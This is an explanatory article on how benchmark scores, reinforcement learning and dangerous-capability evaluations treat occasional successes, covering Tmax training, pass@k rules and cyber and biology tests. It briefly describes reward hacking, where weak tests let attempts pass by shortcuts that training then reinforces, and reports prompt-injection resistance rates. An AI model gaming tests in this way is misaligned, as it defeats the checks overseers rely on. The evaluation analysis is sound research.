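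The score on one attempt is the product of the last two columns, so the table shows how much each contributed to Tmax's advantage over Qwen. On the easier tasks, the advantage came entirely from reliability. Tmax solved 84 of the 100 tasks at least once and Qwen solved 85, but Tmax succeeded on two thirds of its attempts at the tasks it solved, compared with half for Qwen. On the harder tasks, Tmax also solved more tasks at least once, 55 to Qwen's 50, but reliability still accounted for about three quarters of its advantage.

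Qwen may already have been able to solve some of the five extra tasks occasionally. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of solving a task has a 28 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts, and an agent with a 5 per cent chance has an 81 per cent chance. The 39 harder tasks that Qwen never solved could therefore include several with a success rate of a few per cent.

### How Tmax was trained

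In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good solutions. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write thousands of terminal tasks, each with its own tests. In each of 500 training steps, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, and the reward depended only on the outcome.

The quality of the tests mattered. When Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol review the tasks, it rated 76 per cent of the tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. An attempt can pass a weak test by taking a shortcut, and training then makes that shortcut more common. In their own runs, training on the unrepaired tasks raised the score on the easier benchmark from 49.4 to 59.8 per cent, while training on the repaired set of 13,565 tasks raised it to 65.6. Suvarna and colleagues may have tested a version from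 before the repair.

Suvarna and colleagues ran both small models on the easier tasks with four agent programs. Tmax beat Qwen with all four, by 7 to 25 percentage points, so its advantage does not depend on one particular program.

### Choosing one attempt out of 32

Someone using an agent for real work usually has no tests like the benchmark's. To pick one of the 32 attempts, they need a verifier, which is a person, program or model that can tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

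Suvarna and colleagues tested the three models as verifiers on the same 32 attempts by Qwen. The verifier read the task and a log of each attempt's commands and their output, and scored from 0 to 1 how likely the attempt was to have succeeded. The researchers took the attempt with the highest score. The table shows the share of tasks on which that attempt had succeeded. It also shows the share of the possible gain achieved, where 0% is equivalent to picking an attempt at random and 100% to always finding a successful one if there is one.

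| Verifier | Chosen attempt succeeded, easier tasks | Chosen attempt succeeded, harder tasks | Share of possible gain, easier tasks | Share of possible gain, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| The benchmark's tests | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |

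Tmax was much better than Qwen at doing the tasks but hardly better at recognising a success. When Qwen made 32 attempts and chose among them, it did about as well as a single Tmax attempt on the easier tasks and somewhat better on the harder ones. The further training therefore gave roughly the same improvement as 32 attempts and a weak verifier, with a small fraction of the computation at run time.

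Rare successes are especially hard to pick out. Qwen succeeded in one of 32 attempts at a task that involved registering a machine-learning model. As a verifier, it marked 31 of the 32 as successes, so its choice was no better than random. GLM-5.2 picked the right attempt every time.

When successes are rare, even a fairly good verifier can accept more failures than successes. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and wrongly accepts one failure in ten. If the agent succeeds half the time, 32 attempts contain about 16 successes, and 91 per cent of the accepted attempts are correct. If the agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the verifier accepts about 1.6 successes and three failures, so about a third of the accepted attempts are correct. A model that solves every item one time in twenty therefore needs a much more accurate verifier than its pass@32 suggests.

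The verifiers in this experiment only read logs. Suvarna and colleagues suggest letting them write and run their own tests on the finished work, which might recover more of the gain.

The models were also poor at predicting their own success, so their estimates cannot replace repeated runs. Before each task, the researchers asked the model to estimate its chance of success. On the easier tasks, Qwen's estimates were 38 percentage points too high on average, Tmax's 22 and GLM-5.2's 13. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen estimated its chance at 88 per cent and then failed all 32 attempts.

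### What a right-or-wrong reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a training item several times, a program marks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable. With a right-or-wrong reward, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. In the simplest form that Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, describe, the adjustment for one item is

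the average over attempts of (reward − average reward) × (the change that makes that attempt more probable).

If one attempt in 32 succeeds, the average reward is 0.03, so the success has a weight of 0.97 and each failure a weight of −0.03. If all 32 fail or all 32 succeed, every reward equals the average and the adjustment is zero.

The squared weights average p(1 − p), apart from a small correction for the number of attempts. The average of p(1 − p) over the items is the within-item variance, which also determines how fast a score rises with ability. Model A, which always solves five of its 100 items and never solves the others, would learn nothing from training on any of the 100. Model B solves each item 5 per cent of the time, so with 32 attempts per item it would succeed at least once on about 81 of the 100.

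The per-attempt pattern therefore has a second advantage. If the slopes are equal, B's score rises faster than A's for each unit of ability gained. Reinforcement learning on the same items also raises B's ability more than A's. In practice, developers train on items outside the benchmark, so the success rate on the training items matters most. A developer can choose training items that A solves some of the time, even if the benchmark has none.

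Improvement is very slow if successes are too rare. Suppose an item has a slope of 1 and training changes only the model's ability. The average adjustment then raises ability in proportion to p(1 − p), and each unit of ability raises p by p(1 − p), so p grows at a rate proportional to

[p(1 − p)]².

By this equation, a model that starts at a success rate of 5 per cent takes about four times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 20 per cent. Starting at 1 per cent takes about 17 times as long, and starting at 0.1 per cent about 155 times as long. A model that starts at 1 per cent spends three quarters of its time to 50 per cent getting to 5 per cent, so its score would look flat for most of the training and then jump. Real training covers thousands of items at once, and what a model learns on the easier ones can speed up its learning on the harder ones.

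### Getting past zero reward

In training by Ivison and colleagues, all 32 attempts failed on about 40 per cent of the tasks drawn. Their software dropped these groups of attempts and drew other tasks. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. At a 1 per cent success rate, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, compared with 72 per cent of groups of 32.

Prakash and Buvanesh studied the extreme case, in which the model never succeeds. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, a list of connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the success rate stayed at zero throughout.

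Three more elaborate methods also failed. Two of them give credit for intermediate steps by running the model, or a second model, onwards from each step and checking whether it reaches the right answer. If no run reaches it, every step gets the same credit. The third rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, and its training became unstable. All four methods worked on a network with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20 per cent of the time before training.

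Adding easier items solved the problem without any change to the method. When half of the training items had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large networks too. But the easier items had to teach something that carried over to the large networks. The model learned to check two branches and stop when the easier items had two branches of five nodes, and to look up the answer directly in the list when they had five branches of two nodes. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training items and none of the large networks. Mixing all four sizes also worked, so a developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty.

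Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model only on the five-by-five networks, and it then solved about 65 per cent of the ten-by-ten ones, even though the untrained model had solved none of them. A success rate of zero before training therefore did not show that the model was unable to learn the task. The result covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, and the researchers leave open whether the same approach works for mathematics or programming.

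Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, instead used partial credit to take a model from no successes to some. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes, into a programming language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was below about 0.02 per cent.

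Training made no progress with a right-or-wrong reward. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of its test cases that it passed. The model began to improve, but almost no program passed every test, and progress stopped after about 100 steps. They then switched back to the right-or-wrong reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

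A long wait is expected when successes are this rare. Each step involved 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.01 per cent the model would have produced one correct program about every 13 steps. An evaluator who tested the model repeatedly during the wait would have seen hardly any change.

### New items, or old ones made reliable

Both of these experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve items it practically never solved before. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given hundreds. The starting models could already solve nearly every problem that the trained ones could, so training seemed to make existing successes more frequent without adding new ones.

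Kim and colleagues found the same thing on a set of competition mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by how often a small model solved them in 256 attempts before training. After training, 83 per cent of the problems it had solved 65 to 128 times moved into the group it solved more than half the time. Of the problems it had solved one to four times, 61 per cent stayed in the same group and 17 per cent dropped to zero.

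Those drops to zero are weak evidence that training made the problems harder for the model. A problem with a success rate of one in 256 has a 37 per cent chance of producing no success in another 256 attempts, so luck alone could explain a drop to zero on about that share of such problems. The stronger evidence is that so few of the rare successes became common.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the adjustments combine. A training batch contains both easy and hard problems, and a hard problem with no successes contributes nothing to the update. The easier problems alone then determine how the parameters change, which can make the correct answer to the hard problem even less likely.

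Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Yang split the gain on a single attempt into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, being right more often when finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts. Most of the change came from finishing in time when limits were tight, and from being right more often when there was enough room. The third part, net of problems that went the other way, never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

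Eight failures are a lenient test of whether a problem is newly solvable after training, because a model with a success rate of up to 31 per cent could plausibly fail eight times. Yang therefore looked more closely at 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and five proved to be real differences. In the largest batch, of 121 problems, the starting model solved 87 when it had 56 more attempts at each.

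Other results show the opposite, mostly on tasks where the starting model was weak. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on several kinds of problem, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, pass@1 mostly rose while pass@1,024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1,024 from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent.

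Cheng and colleagues explain both results by a shift between strategies. Training can make a problem solvable by favouring a rarely used strategy that happens to work on it, or unsolvable by suppressing the only strategy that works. In their test, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the starting model. But 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers would often miss a rare strategy, so some of these strategies may not have been new.

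Two further studies gave the starting model 256 attempts at each problem and still found a large gap between it and the trained model. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. The trained model solved 96.3 per cent of 300 problems and the starting model 85.7 per cent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts and 10.6 at 256, so more attempts would probably have narrowed it further.

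*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares two kinds of training for competitive programming. Training a model to judge solutions raised its success rate per attempt, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts stayed about the same, at 57 to 59 per cent. Also training it to write solutions raised that share to about 73 per cent.

Some evidence that training adds new abilities comes from too few attempts to be conclusive. In *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information, the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in 16. That could mean that the trained model solves new problems, but it could equally mean that its odds of success on each problem had risen about eightfold, in which case the starting model would catch up with eight times as many attempts. *PRISM* (2026) reports that success rates on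 programming problems the model had failed before training rose steadily during training, but a measured rate of zero can hide a small chance of success.

Whether training loses rare successes also depends on the method. In the plain method, each item's influence is proportional to how much its success rate, p, changes with the parameters. GRPO, a widely used variant, multiplies that influence by 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), which gives items with rare successes more influence. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a weight close to 1/p. For an item with a 5 per cent success rate, the weight is 1 in the plain method, 4.6 in GRPO and, if there are enough attempts, about 20 in the 2026 proposal. At 50 per cent, the weights are 1, 2 and about 2.

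The paper tested the new weights on two small Qwen models and four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO lowered pass@k when k was large, as in the earlier studies. The new method beat both GRPO and the starting model on pass@k in seven of the eight comparisons, and with a single attempt it did about as well as GRPO or better. The new weights still cannot help with an item that has no successes, because its adjustment is zero.

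If training mainly makes occasional successes reliable, a model's pass@k roughly indicates how much its single-attempt score can rise. Tmax's training closed 30 per cent of the gap between Qwen's score and its pass@32 on the easier terminal tasks, and 29 per cent on the harder ones. If training closed the same share of the gap for models that now score 5 per cent, model B would reach about 28 per cent and the long-tailed model E about 15. Model A would stay at 5 per cent, because its pass@32 is no higher than its score. The estimate ignores any items a model could solve only after training. There may have been up to about five of these among the 89 harder terminal tasks.

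## How dangerous-capability tests count occasional successes

AI companies and government institutes test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it could speed up AI research. The evaluator must decide how to count a task that the model completes on only some attempts. Model A always solves the same five items out of 100, and model B solves every item one time in twenty. Depending on how the evaluator counts, model B can look far more dangerous than model A or not dangerous at all.

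If an item counts when the model solves it at least once in ten attempts, A scores 5 and B scores about 40. B has a 5 per cent chance on each attempt, so its chance of solving a given item within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. If an item counts only when the model's single-attempt success rate is at least 10 per cent, A still scores 5 but B scores 0. Evaluators have used both rules, which are easy to confuse when there are few attempts.

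### A 10 per cent pass rate, measured in ten attempts

The second rule comes from Anthropic's early safety tests. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to manage catastrophic risks from its models (Anthropic 2023). In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, it set a warning threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes the threshold, which required the model to pass at least half of a list of tasks with a pass rate of at least 10 per cent, "i.e. succeeding at one in ten attempts".

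With ten attempts per item, a single success gives an observed pass rate of 10 per cent, which meets the threshold. Estimating the pass rate this way raises B's score from 0 to about 40. More attempts lower it again. With 20 attempts, an item needs two successes and B scores 26 on average. B's average falls to 10 with 50 attempts and 3 with 100, while A scores 5 throughout.

Ten attempts also miss some items that should count, because a model that succeeds on an item exactly 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten.

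Requiring a model to pass half of the tasks does not remove the problem if the list is short. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten tasks and gets ten attempts at each, it has a 37 per cent chance of solving at least five of them at least once, even though its true pass rate is below 10 per cent on every task. This may be acceptable for a warning threshold, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

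Anthropic has since replaced this policy. In October 2024 it defined its thresholds as abilities described in words, such as independently conducting complex AI research. The third version, published in February 2026, still ties stronger safeguards to capability thresholds (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also defines its thresholds in words, as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. With thresholds like these, someone still has to decide how often a model must succeed before it counts as having the ability.

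### One success in 16 attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) used different scoring rules for three cybersecurity tests. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had to find text hidden on a vulnerable system. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the most favourable 12 of the 16 runs, one success in 16 runs is enough to pass, so the figure is really pass@16. The usual estimate averages over every possible choice of 12 runs, which would give a challenge with one success in 16 a score of 0.75.

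The second test, Cyber Range, had 15 scenarios in simulated networks, and a model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 passed 11 scenarios and the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. A difference of one scenario may be luck. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt at a scenario, it passes 56 per cent of the time, so two sets of 16 attempts by the same model would give different results nearly half the time. GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model with a lower total, passed one scenario that both later models failed.

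For the third test, CVE-Bench, OpenAI reported pass@1, the average success rate, over three runs. Its staff considered these challenges relatively straightforward and wanted to know whether the model solved them consistently. They said consistency matters because it affects the cost of each success and because defenders may notice repeated attempts.

OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests necessary, but not sufficient, for its "High" level of cyber capability. A model like B could do fairly well on the first two tests but would score only 5 per cent on the third.

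Scores based on many attempts can also rise quickly while reliability is still low. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If both figures are pass@12 and every challenge was equally hard, the single-attempt success rate rose from 2.6 to only 11 per cent. If instead each model always solved some challenges and never solved the rest, the newer model would have reliably solved nearly three times as many.

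By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because they had become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses newer tests with fewer attempts. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known software flaws, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Otherwise it gets partial credit for every milestone it reached in any of the five, even if no single attempt reached them all. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. It also totals the text the model generated over all four attempts, so readers can see how much the retries added.

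| Rule | Where evaluators used it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate of at least 10% | Claude 3 (2024) | 5 | 0 |
| Average success rate | CVE-Bench (March 2026) | 5 | 5 |
| At least one success in 4 | SRE-Bench (September 2026) | 5 | 19 |
| At least one success in 5 | ExploitBench, full credit (September 2026) | 5 | 23 |
| At least one success in 10 | The Claude 3 rule, estimated from ten attempts | 5 | 40 |
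| At least one success in 12 | Capture-the-flag challenges (March 2026) | 5 | 46 |
| At least one success in 16 | Cyber Range (March 2026) | 5 | 56 |

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports both the average success rate and the number of challenges solved at least once for CyScenarioBench, its set of long cybersecurity scenarios. Dividing the average success rate by the share of challenges solved at least once gives the model's average success rate on those challenges.

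| Model | Solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on solved challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 10 | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 looks fairly close to GPT-5.6 Sol if we count the challenges each model solved at least once, but Sol's average success rate is about two and a half times GPT-5.4's. The comparison is rough because the set of challenges shrank from 11 to 10 between the two tests.

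### Ten attempts at one simulated network

For its largest tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead runs a model about ten times on a single long exercise and publishes the number of successes. One such exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an early result of two successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI later reported three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That version was also the first model to complete a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

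These counts estimate p directly for one item and require no choice of rule, but an estimate from ten attempts is imprecise. Three successes in ten fit any success rate from about 9 to 61 per cent, and six fit any from 30 to 85 per cent. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, they would differ by three or more successes 37 per cent of the time.

NIST, the US standards agency, drew a firmer conclusion from less evidence. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and NIST took this to indicate that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. One success proves that success is possible, but the rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 39 per cent.

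NIST also measured how far each attempt got. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Partial progress is informative because in multi-step tasks like this one, a small gain on every step can sharply raise the success rate on the whole exercise.

Sometimes one model never solves a task and a later model solves it every time, which leaves no occasional successes to count. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's hardest exercise, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of GPT-6.2 Astra runs as 12, and 12 successes in a row rule out a success rate below 78 per cent at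 95 per cent confidence. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

### What a failed attempt costs

Counting items solved at least once suits risks where attempts are cheap, the attacker can recognise success, and failures do the attacker no harm. Cyberattacks often meet the first two conditions. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at about $50. If a model succeeded 5 per cent of the time at that price, a success would take 20 attempts on average and cost about $1,000. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assesses cyber risk by how far a model could lower the cost of a high-impact attack. By that standard, a 5 per cent success rate makes each success 20 times as expensive as it would be if every attempt worked,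 but it may still be cheap.

The third condition depends on the defenders. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the defenders shut the attacker out, and each failure has a probability c of getting the attacker shut out. The chance of eventual success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)c).

If failures carry no risk, c is 0 and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually solve any item with p above zero. With p at 5 per cent, the chance of eventual success is 84 per cent if one failure in 100 gets the attacker shut out, and 34 per cent if one in ten does. If every failure does, only the first attempt matters and the chance is 5 per cent. Counting an item as solved after one success in many attempts therefore assumes that c is close to zero. That was true in AISI's Zero Energy test, where no security team was watching, but c would be higher on a closely monitored network.

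The attacker's aim matters too. Someone who wants to break into one particular system, and can retry freely, gains more from model B, which will eventually break in. Model A helps only if that system is among the five it always solves. But someone who would accept any of the 100 systems, and can't risk a failed attempt, gains more from model A, provided they know which five those are.

Biological risks often do not meet the first two conditions, because a laboratory experiment takes time and materials, and someone without expertise may not recognise bad advice. According to OpenAI's Astra card, the company is less concerned about one harmful answer getting past a single layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If the attacker could not check the answers, the chance that all of them were right would shrink with each step, as it does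 for other multi-step items.

OpenAI scores several of its biology tests by average accuracy and compares the result with human experts. On 156 questions about faults in laboratory procedures, Astra averaged 48.4 per cent, above the threshold of 36.4 per cent, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. The average does not show whether Astra misses the same questions every time, so it is unclear whether asking again would help the user.

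AI research is closer to the cyber case, since a researcher can often check a proposed fix by rerunning the experiment. In March 2026, however, OpenAI scored pass@1 on 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best score was 8.33 per cent, for GPT-5.2-Codex. That would fit five successes in 60 attempts, with three attempts at each problem, and the successes could have come from as few as two problems or as many as five. OpenAI has since replaced the test, partly because some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

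When OpenAI tests a model's resistance to misuse, an attacker makes n attempts to get harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. The model's score is therefore pass^n, and one minus that score is the attacker's pass@n.

Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of tests that hid instructions in outside material, such as a web page, to redirect it. If every such attack had the same 0.21 per cent chance of working, 100 independent attacks would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would have an 88 per cent chance. If instead a fixed 0.21 per cent of the attacks always worked and the rest never did, repeating a failed attack would never work, but an attacker who found a successful one could use it every time.
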